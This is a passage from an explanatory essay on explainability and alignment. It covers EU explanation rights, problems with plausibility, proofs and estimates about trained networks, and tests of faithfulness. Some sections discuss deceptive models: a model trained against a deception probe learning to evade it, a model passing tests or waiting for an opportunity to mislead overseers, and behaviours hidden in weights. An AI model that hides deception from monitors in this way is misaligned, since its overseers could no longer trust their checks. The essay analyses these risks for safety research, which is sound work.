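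In the same year, Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although machine-learning conferences kept accepting papers that used the word as if it were a mathematical term. Lipton also thought most of the techniques being studied did not fit the pressing problems of deployed systems. Some researchers have preferred to build models that people can read from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes readable models as crucial for high-stakes decisions and includes better decision trees and scoring systems among its ten grand challenges. A decision tree is a short series of questions, and a scoring system is a list of points that a person can add up by hand.

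European law gave companies another reason to care about explainability. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to create a "right to explanation" in the EU by 2018, but lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether it did. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) leaves that dispute aside and reads Articles 13 to 15 as mainly giving people information about automated decision-making, not a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

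A case about a phone contract has since partly clarified the matter. An Austrian mobile operator rejected a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month, and according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) the customer had a good credit score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of how the company reached its decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, but need not reveal the algorithm. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the ruling as requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles, and allowing proceedings to be held in private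 where they involve trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act contains a more explicit right. Under *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, a person affected by a decision that an organisation based on an AI system's output can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by FPF, a privacy think tank, says the list includes areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

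Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not have much practical effect yet. An amendment to the act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before that date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that keeps its credit model unchanged might therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc gives this as one reason why the article's practical impact may be limited.

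These laws concern individual decisions about individual people. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that let people effectively challenge decisions about matters such as credit, insurance and housing. That is reasonable, but whether a bank's model pursues what the bank intends is a different question. A bank could give every rejected applicant a clear and honest explanation of a model that is misaligned with the bank's aims. It could also break the law by using a perfectly aligned model that it couldn't explain.

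### Explanation when the objective is incomplete

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue more generally that a system needs explaining when people have stated the problem incompletely. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure where a missile is can calculate how uncertain they are and reason with that estimate, but they can't do this for a requirement that nobody has written down. For example, developers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to put fully into code.

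Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations when the problem is specified completely enough or the stakes are low enough. People trust aircraft collision avoidance systems because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the systems in real use. Some researchers have likewise formally defined privacy and certain kinds of fairness, and they can work with those definitions directly.

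Explainability and alignment meet here because an incomplete objective also makes validation hard. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering how likely patients are to stick to the treatment. Such a system could meet its specification perfectly. If it lists the factors behind each recommendation, a doctor who knows that patients often give up drugs with unpleasant side effects may notice that none of the factors relate to side effects. However, the doctor supplies the missing requirement. Someone who had never thought about whether patients take their pills could read the same explanation and find nothing wrong.

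Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to reveal such gaps. A trial that followed patients for a year would probably reveal this gap too, even if no one knew how the system works. Explanations are most valuable, and the argument for looking inside a system is strongest, where a trial would be too slow or too dangerous.

Doshi-Velez and Kim would ideally test an explanation's quality on the real task, for example by checking whether doctors who receive explanations catch more errors. In a cheaper experiment, ordinary people receive an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output. In the cheapest method, which involves no people, researchers choose a formal measure to stand in for explanation quality, such as how few features a model uses, and try to improve it. They need earlier experiments with people to show that the measure reflects how good an explanation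 is.

### Explanations that only look right

Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is, has been a popular measure of explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), reviewed papers that proposed new methods and warned against confusing plausibility with correctness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), report from this review that 68 of the 181 papers with quantitative evaluations used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria.

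Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to mark the parts of an input that matter and comparing these with the parts that the explanation highlights. A common measure is intersection over union. If H is the set of pixels that a person marked and M is the set that the explanation highlights, then

IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Suppose a radiologist outlines a tumour of 100 pixels, and an explanation highlights 100 pixels, 80 of them inside the outline. The score is 80/120, or about 0.67. Now suppose the model ignores the tumour and relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. A faithful explanation would highlight the label and score 0. An edge detector, which traces outlines in any image without using the model, might score quite well. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns about both problems. The first is especially serious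 for anyone checking alignment, because explanations that would expose a misaligned model get low scores.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh go further and argue that plausibility is a bad criterion even when explanation methods are assumed to be reasonably faithful. People and models decide in different ways, so the reasons a person would give are not the right answers for a model. People can also understand an explanation without finding it plausible. Whether they find it plausible depends on the explanation and on what they already believe, so their judgment adds no information about the model beyond what the explanation contains.

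Jin, Li and Hamarneh worry mainly about trust. A plausible explanation makes a user more inclined to accept a decision, and there will always be some wrong decisions with plausible explanations, which they call misleading explanations. As in the maze example, if explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong decisions, the likelihood ratio is 1:1, and the user learns nothing about which decisions to reject. A user who is convinced every time will do exactly as well as the AI system alone. Jin and colleagues want a person and a system together to do better than either could separately, which requires the person to know when to overrule the system.

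In an experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately misled 47 law students into trusting a model for bail decisions more, by showing them explanations that concealed the unfair grounds for its decisions. Most researchers who measure plausibility don't intend to mislead anyone, but a method that developers tune for plausibility alone could still end up producing similar explanations.

Other researchers still defend plausibility. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls it a prerequisite for intelligibility, because people use their intuitions to make sense of things. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps it as a criterion partly because it makes people more willing to accept explanations. This reason seems weak, since acceptance is only good if the explanation deserves it. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*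 (2022) gives a better reason, which is that doctors can use an explanation's plausibility to spot likely errors. Jin, Li and Hamarneh leave room for this by accepting plausibility as an intermediate measure, provided that researchers make it correlate with something users need to know, such as whether the decision is right.

### Where researchers place interpretability

Alignment researchers classify interpretability in several ways, and the classification affects what they expect of it. Ji and colleagues put it under assurance, along with safety evaluations and checks of compliance with human values, and separate it from the training meant to align a system. On this view, interpretability provides evidence about whether that training worked.

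Ji and colleagues also list interpretability as one of four objectives of alignment, along with robustness, controllability and ethicality. By that standard, the machine that reads postal codes is not fully aligned, even if it never makes a mistake. The survey's own definition of alignment does not obviously require interpretability. One could reply that people often want systems they can understand, so an unreadable system fails to give them something they intended. But then interpretability is one of many things people want, and its importance depends on the system.

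Andrew Critch and David Krueger's ARCHES (2020), a research agenda on AI and human survival, separates the two problems more cleanly. It describes using an AI system as delegation, which requires people to comprehend, instruct and control the system. Transparency and explainability come under comprehension, while learning people's preferences comes under instruction. This nearly matches the distinction between explaining a system and giving it the right aims. ARCHES also discusses many people delegating to many systems, where fully understanding each system might not prevent harm from their interactions.

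Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives interpretability a supporting role. It describes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, then use monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if they have failed. Interpretability is an "enabler" that can strengthen both. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, has objected to using interpretability as a final inspection, and the plan does not depend on it for that.

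Shah, Irpan and colleagues nevertheless define misalignment in a way that gives interpretability a substantial role. They call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they count harm it causes without realising it as a mistake. In their example, an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. If the agent had known, the same action would have been misalignment. An investigator who saw only the burnt-out line could not tell which it was. Their notion of knowing is very broad and includes biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, so misalignment will often be hard to distinguish from a mistake even with access to the model's internals.

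In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose making interpretability a design principle. Developers would build networks from separate modules that an auditor can inspect, keep few features active at a time, and permanently record which internal components produced each decision. Auditors, insurers and buyers could then demand evidence about a model's internals before trusting it. The paper lists mechanistic interpretability as an alignment approach alongside red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Of the approaches the paper compares, it credits only interpretability with causal understanding.

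Sengupta and colleagues' argument does not fully support their title. They define interpretability as how well people can understand a model's internal behaviour and alignment as whether its behaviour fits human goals and values, so neither is a form of the other. In one of their examples, a regulator reads a model's modules to confirm that its decision rules comply with norms against discrimination. Those norms come from outside the model, and a model with equally readable modules could break them. Readable design is easier to defend as a way to make checking possible. Sengupta and colleagues admit that it trades off against a model's capacity, that current tools do not yet scale to the leading models, and that interpretability can turn into "explanation theater", their term for compelling stories about a model that fail under scrutiny.

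### What each field can give the other

Explainability's most straightforward contribution to alignment is diagnosis. In *Dimensions of Explainability in AI Alignment*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025) argue that developers cannot anticipate every failure, so people must keep overseeing systems in use, and that this oversight should be based on explanations. They would judge an explanation partly by its "actionability", meaning whether an auditor who sees an undesirable output can infer from the explanation how to adjust the model. They would test this by giving people an explanation and checking whether those people can then change the model's behaviour as they want. They also want explanations that lay users can follow, but warn that simplifying an explanation can make it less true.

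Researchers can also edit a model's internals directly. Sengupta and colleagues describe removing or reweighting components to suppress an unwanted behaviour while preserving the rest. Such an edit tests an explanation as well as changing the model, since an edit based on the wrong component will usually fail. Mini and colleagues found that edits to their maze agent worked only partly. Even a fully successful edit only produces the behaviour the editor chose, so the editor still has to know what the model should do.

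A more ambitious idea is to train on signals from inside the model. Developers could run a probe for deception during training and lower the model's score whenever the probe detected it. ARC hopes to do something similar with a much more powerful tool, which would estimate from the learned algorithm how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until that estimate was acceptably small.

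Shah, Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. If the monitor is a probe that detects deception, the model can improve its score either by ceasing to deceive or by representing deception in a form the probe does not recognise, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a probe flags 90 of the 100 and no honest ones. If the developers discard every flagged model, 910 are left, of which 10 are deceptive, or about 1.1%. If they instead train the 90 flagged models until the probe no longer flags them, and half become honest while half learn to evade it, they keep all 1,000 models, of which 55 are deceptive, or 5.5%. This training reduces the number of deceptive models from 100 to 55, but it also makes passing the probe weaker evidence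 of alignment, because a model that passes is now about five times as likely to be deceptive as one that passed when the developers used the probe only for checking.

Developers could train on one probe and keep another for checking, though a model that learns to evade the first may also evade the second. ARC aims to make its estimator robust even against a model that training has pushed to evade it, and thinks this will require watching the algorithm form during training. If this worked, the objection would be much weaker, but nobody has built such an estimator for a leading model.

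### What a perfect explanation would leave undone

Even if ARC's tools worked perfectly, the plan would still need "something to align to". The ARC researcher who describes the plan calls this the most neglected part of the agenda, and observes that no concise set of mathematical rules has ever captured morality well. He thinks the best current ideas combine deference to what the user later decides with deference to the system's guess about what some idealised future version of the user would decide. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to defer in either way.

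He thinks the most plausible aim is a system that helps people stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. Such a system would have to improve a user's situation in that user's eventual judgement, without simply influencing the user to judge it favourably. A perfect explanation would help greatly because it would show developers how the system chooses its actions, which partly determines whether it improves people's lives or only their opinion of their lives.

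Even a complete explanation of an algorithm leaves open whose judgement should count. Suppose a patient wants to stop taking a cholesterol drug because it makes her tired, and in ten years she will wish she had continued. With a complete explanation of the clinical system, her doctor could see whether it gives more weight to what she wants now or to what she will want then. The doctor and the patient would still have to decide which of the two it should serve.

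## What can and cannot be proved about a trained network

Suppose the doctor, the patient and the developers agree that the clinical system must never recommend more than 80 milligrams of the cholesterol drug a day. Validation is then complete for this one rule, and only verification remains. Even with full access to the trained network's weights and a rule that a computer can check, the developers will find it surprisingly hard to prove that the network obeys the rule.

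### What a clean test record proves

Passing tests can only put an upper bound on how often the system breaks the rule. If the system passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln(0.05) rounded.

After 10,000 clean tests, the developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system recommends an overdose in fewer than 3 uses out of 10,000. At a million uses a day, that could still mean nearly 300 recommended overdoses a day. The true number may well be zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that it is.

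The developers would need three billion clean tests to get the bound down to one in a billion. At one test a second this would take 95 years, though a thousand copies of the system could finish in five weeks. The developers also need a way to check all three billion outputs, which is easy for a dose limit but very hard for a rule against deceiving people. The count applies only to the network tested, so if they find an overdose and retrain the network to remove it, the retrained network has no test record.

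If a system is used a million times a day, even a bound of one failure per billion uses allows about one failure every thousand days. A hospital might accept that rate for dosing errors that a pharmacist would probably catch, but it is much less reassuring for failures that nobody could undo.

### Rice's theorem

A proof could do better than any number of tests because it also covers inputs that nobody tried. Several papers use a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to argue that a general proof procedure for alignment is impossible. The theorem applies to properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. For any such property, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

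The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for overdoses. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, they could write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then recommends 500 milligrams to every patient. The new program recommends an overdose if P halts, and otherwise never reaches that step. The checker's result would therefore show whether P halts. Since no program can determine this in every case, a perfect checker cannot exist.

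*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies an alignment test on its inputs and outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to any system that could carry out every possible computation given enough time and memory. The paper also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any formal framework rich enough to reason about such a system leaves some true statements about the system's safety unprovable. This argument doesn't show that the statements developers need to prove are among the unprovable ones.

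These results concern arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works on all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. The theorem applies to operating systems as much as to AI, yet engineers proved that the seL4 kernel meets its specification, which they could do because they wrote it with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture, instead of trying to establish it afterwards for whatever model training produces, and that every system should be guaranteed to halt.

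The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A network with fixed weights, a maximum input length and numbers of finite precision performs a fixed number of operations for each output and then stops. In principle, trying every input would show whether it ever recommends an overdose. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 inputs of just ten tokens, which is too many to try. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, which a clever proof might reduce. An agent that runs the network repeatedly and writes itself unlimited notes comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but the theorem would not apply if the agent's steps and memory were capped.

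Even the general claim is disputed. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) formalized traits such as being moral or contained, and found that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

### Causal abstraction and rival explanations

Researchers can prove something about 10^47 inputs without trying them all only if they know enough about how the network works for one argument to cover many inputs. This assumes they can establish which algorithm the network carries out. The most developed account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against "just-so" stories about a model.

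In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Researchers propose a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change to the activations.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for the maze agent has one inner variable, the location of the exit. Researchers run the agent in maze A, but replace the activations that supposedly encode this location with the ones from maze B. If the activations do encode it, the agent will head for the exit's location in maze B. Mini and colleagues did something similar with their agent's 11 cheese channels. The share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and a score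 of 100% looks like excellent evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network could pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for candidate explanations. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole job on their own, and found 85 that were perfectly accurate. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They then started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network's activations. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

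The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Larger models might behave differently. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

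Having several explanations for the same network is not always a problem. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the level of detail the researcher chooses, so a network will naturally have more than one. For somebody checking alignment, rival explanations are harmless if they predict the same behavior on every input that matters, but dangerous if they agree only on the test inputs, as "go to the exit" and "go to green" did.

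In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that a perfect match between an algorithm and a network can easily be meaningless. Most researchers allow only linear maps between activations and variables, which amounts to assuming that a network stores each variable along certain directions in its activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, for the kinds of swap that researchers use in practice.

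The theorem needs a few assumptions, mainly that the activations in each layer still identify the input uniquely and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting that produces it. The map can then use the activations as a label for the input, look up what the algorithm would compute, and choose replacement activations that lead to the required answer. Because the map itself computes the answer, the score provides no information about how the network computes it. Under these assumptions, both maze algorithms would fit the agent perfectly over the training mazes, whichever one the agent had learned.

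Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem in experiments with Pythia, a set of language models, on a task about names. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply "Juana". With a complex enough map, a simple algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

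But the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names, it failed on sentences with another set. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model. Researchers can therefore get more meaningful results by keeping the map simple and testing it on inputs unlike those used to train it. Choosing a linear map still assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

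### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof about a network's outputs can be valid even if the explanation behind it is wrong or is one of several. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which a poor explanation produces a weak guarantee but never a false one.

Their networks receive four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. Each is a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its single layer is 32 numbers wide and performs only attention, which means it gives each input a weight and copies information from the inputs according to those weights. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

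The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million. This takes some 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64. The researchers wanted shorter proofs, so they examined the weights and found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. It then copies what it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest number.

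One of their proofs shows that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that combine those numbers. Other proofs save more work by grouping inputs and assuming the worst case in each group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
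| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the inputs and assume the worst in each group | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But the guarantees soon get much weaker as computation is reduced further. Some of the 102 proof methods that the team tried guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, even though the networks were almost always right.

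The guarantees weaken because researchers have to assume the worst about everything their explanation leaves out. Each simplification introduces a small error. These errors mostly don't build up in the real network, but the proof has to allow for them building up unless somebody can show why they don't. For example, the attention mechanism multiplies several tables of weights together. Gross and colleagues studied a network with one layer, compared with the dozens in large language models. When they simplified each table separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

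*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the method is also used to grade explanations. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee, a shorter proof or both. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare rival accounts of networks that learn to combine operations such as rearrangements of five objects. Its own account gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier accounts did. The guarantee came close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks, but the account is presumably incomplete for the others. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) returned to networks that do clock arithmetic. Earlier researchers had described the Fourier method but left one type of layer largely unexplained, and this paper gave a formal proof of how that layer contributes to the calculation.

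More recent proofs concern language models, but only small parts of them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers replaced some of a trained model's attention components with short programs to make it easier to analyse. They then used an automated solver to verify a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The proof does not cover the rest of the model or any other prompts.

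*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies formal proof to an interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, instead of to the model. A sparse autoencoder's features are informative only if its reconstruction stays close to the real activations. Ladner and Althoff took a sentence, defined a region of inputs that includes every way of replacing its words with synonyms, and calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the reconstruction error in that region. In GPT-2, this limit rose in the later layers. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the rise was not caused only by a weak proof method.

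Ladner and Althoff then retrained one autoencoder with the proof in mind and reduced the limit by about 90%. Yet only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence could be proved to stay in the top 20 for every choice of synonyms. The tool may not be the only cause, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next token 21% of the time. Their calculations also treat each layer separately, because current verification software cannot handle the whole model.

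All of this work benefits from specifications that are easy to write down. "The largest of four numbers" and the 80-milligram limit have exact definitions, but nobody has an exact definition of "does not deceive its users". The guarantees are also far too loose to rule out rare disasters. A proof that a network is right at least 95.3% of the time allows it to be wrong up to 4.7% of the time, whereas the three-billion-test calculation was about a rate of one in a billion.

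### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case proofs and settle for estimates that assume errors combine in a typical way. The Alignment Research Center funded their project and focuses its own research on such estimates. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how they could help with failures too rare to show up in tests.

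If a catastrophe happens only when a model's output meets three independent conditions at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Observing one through testing alone would take about 10^18 tests. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million tests in total, and multiply the results.

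The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the same inputs trigger all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that was deliberately waiting for an opportunity might behave this way. ARC observes that no single neuron can be deceptive, but that analyzing neurons one at a time would still fail because deception lies in how the parts interact. Its researchers want to break a model into simple pieces that cannot "conspire" with one another.

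The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network and never assumes that unseen cases resemble the seen ones, though the term has no formal definition yet. ARC gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A statistician would guess that the average output is about 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from an expected average of 0, and had no explanation for the hundred results, would adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs and still put the average extremely close to 0. A deceptive model could pass a hundred tests precisely to encourage the statistician's guess, so the mechanistic estimate can be reasonable even though it seems perverse.

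The central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is roughly that every type of network has a mechanistic method that estimates the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. With N random samples, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs, so the mechanistic method's error must be no larger than this.

The method receives the weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to any human. The principle requires good estimates for questions chosen at random, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer. ARC asks the method only to match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit, but expects it to do far better on trained networks.

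ARC gives an example from number theory, the fraction of whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. The Liouville function λ is +1 for these numbers and −1 for the rest. λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. If S is the average of λ over the range, the fraction is (1 + S)/2.

Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers at random and find that 520 have an even count and 480 an odd one, so the values of λ add up to 40. Sampling gives S ≈ 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC's estimator presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the value at one number is no guide to the value at another. It therefore treats the unchecked values as averaging zero, and its estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the truth, because even and odd counts are almost exactly equally common.

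When ARC published the example, mathematicians had proved the first presumption but not the second, which ARC said would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis was later found with AI, in November 2026. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis implies that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than the square root of N, much as it would for N coin flips, which is enough to justify an estimate close to zero.

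ARC was willing to use the estimate without a proof. It holds that if a presumption like this is false, some structure always makes it so, and that pointing out this structure to the estimator could correct the result. This makes the estimate weaker than a proof. The guarantees of Gross and colleagues hold no matter what the researchers failed to notice, whereas ARC's estimate may be badly wrong if the network has a structure that the explanation leaves out.

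So far, the approach works best on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, with random weights. The algorithm starts from the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the inputs and calculates what these become after each layer, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Sampling N inputs is "essentially useless" for estimating probabilities well below 1/N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic the algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

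Training creates the kind of structure that this algorithm ignores, and ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly that becomes a problem. It is a collection of tiny networks, many of them trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these that ARC analysed has 10 weights, and a short calculation from the weights gives its error rate, about 1 in 13,000. The researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights.

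Researchers have worked out what several of the 16 hidden neurons do in a network with 432 weights. For example, one neuron keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But they could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and they would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate as good as one from sampling. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

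ARC acknowledges that it has no fully understood, non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator. It has also spent very little time on realistic inputs. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask it for homework help, so ARC would measure such things by sampling. It considers this acceptable because the world that produces the inputs, unlike a model, has not been trained to look good. ARC hopes eventually to detect when a model produces a good output for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state this as a precise conjecture.

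In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which he gives less than even odds. He notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems, but nobody can currently predict the rate from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within a year.

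Arguments from cryptography suggest that a finished network can contain hidden behaviours that nobody could find efficiently, even with full access to its weights. ARC therefore plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it. A developer could do this for its own models, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not.

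## Tests of whether explanations are true to the network

An auditor who cannot prove anything about a network may still have an explanation of how it works. Before relying on that explanation, the auditor needs to know whether it matches what the network computes. Even a convincing explanation may not, so researchers test explanations by experiment. They alter the parts of the network an explanation names, apply the method that produced it to networks they have scrambled or built themselves, and check whether it helps people predict what the network will do.

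### Removing and replacing components

Suppose an explanation of the maze agent names a small circuit that supposedly guides it to the exit. Researchers can disable the circuit by replacing its activations with others, such as their averages over many mazes. If the agent then gets lost, the circuit was necessary. They can also keep the circuit and replace everything else. If the agent still gets out, the circuit is sufficient. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, turn both ideas into scores, where M is the network's average performance:

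necessity = 1 − M(circuit replaced) / M(intact network)

sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(intact network)

Suppose the intact agent escapes from 95% of mazes, but from only 19% without the circuit and 76% with the circuit alone. Removing the circuit eliminates 80% of the agent's performance, and the circuit alone preserves 80%, so both scores are 0.8. The survey recommends comparing these scores with those of randomly chosen components, since damage to almost any part of a network can hurt its performance. Researchers should also check other behaviours, because a circuit that seems to find exits may only keep the agent moving.

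These tests can mislead in both directions. Networks often have several pathways that do the same job, so a component that normally does the whole job can look unnecessary because another takes over when researchers disable it. Replacing activations also puts the rest of the network in an unnatural state. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion and measures how often it leads to the wrong choice between two circuits. Among candidates from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks, a standard faithfulness score ranked the circuit with the worse behaviour higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. That is much better than chance, but a search program that tries thousands of circuits and keeps the one with the highest score is likely to select partly for the score's errors.

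### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their software reported that regions of the salmon's brain predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it had made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

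In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this kind on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. If a map depends on what the classifier learned, it should change a great deal. Some methods passed, but others still produced maps that outlined the object in the photograph.

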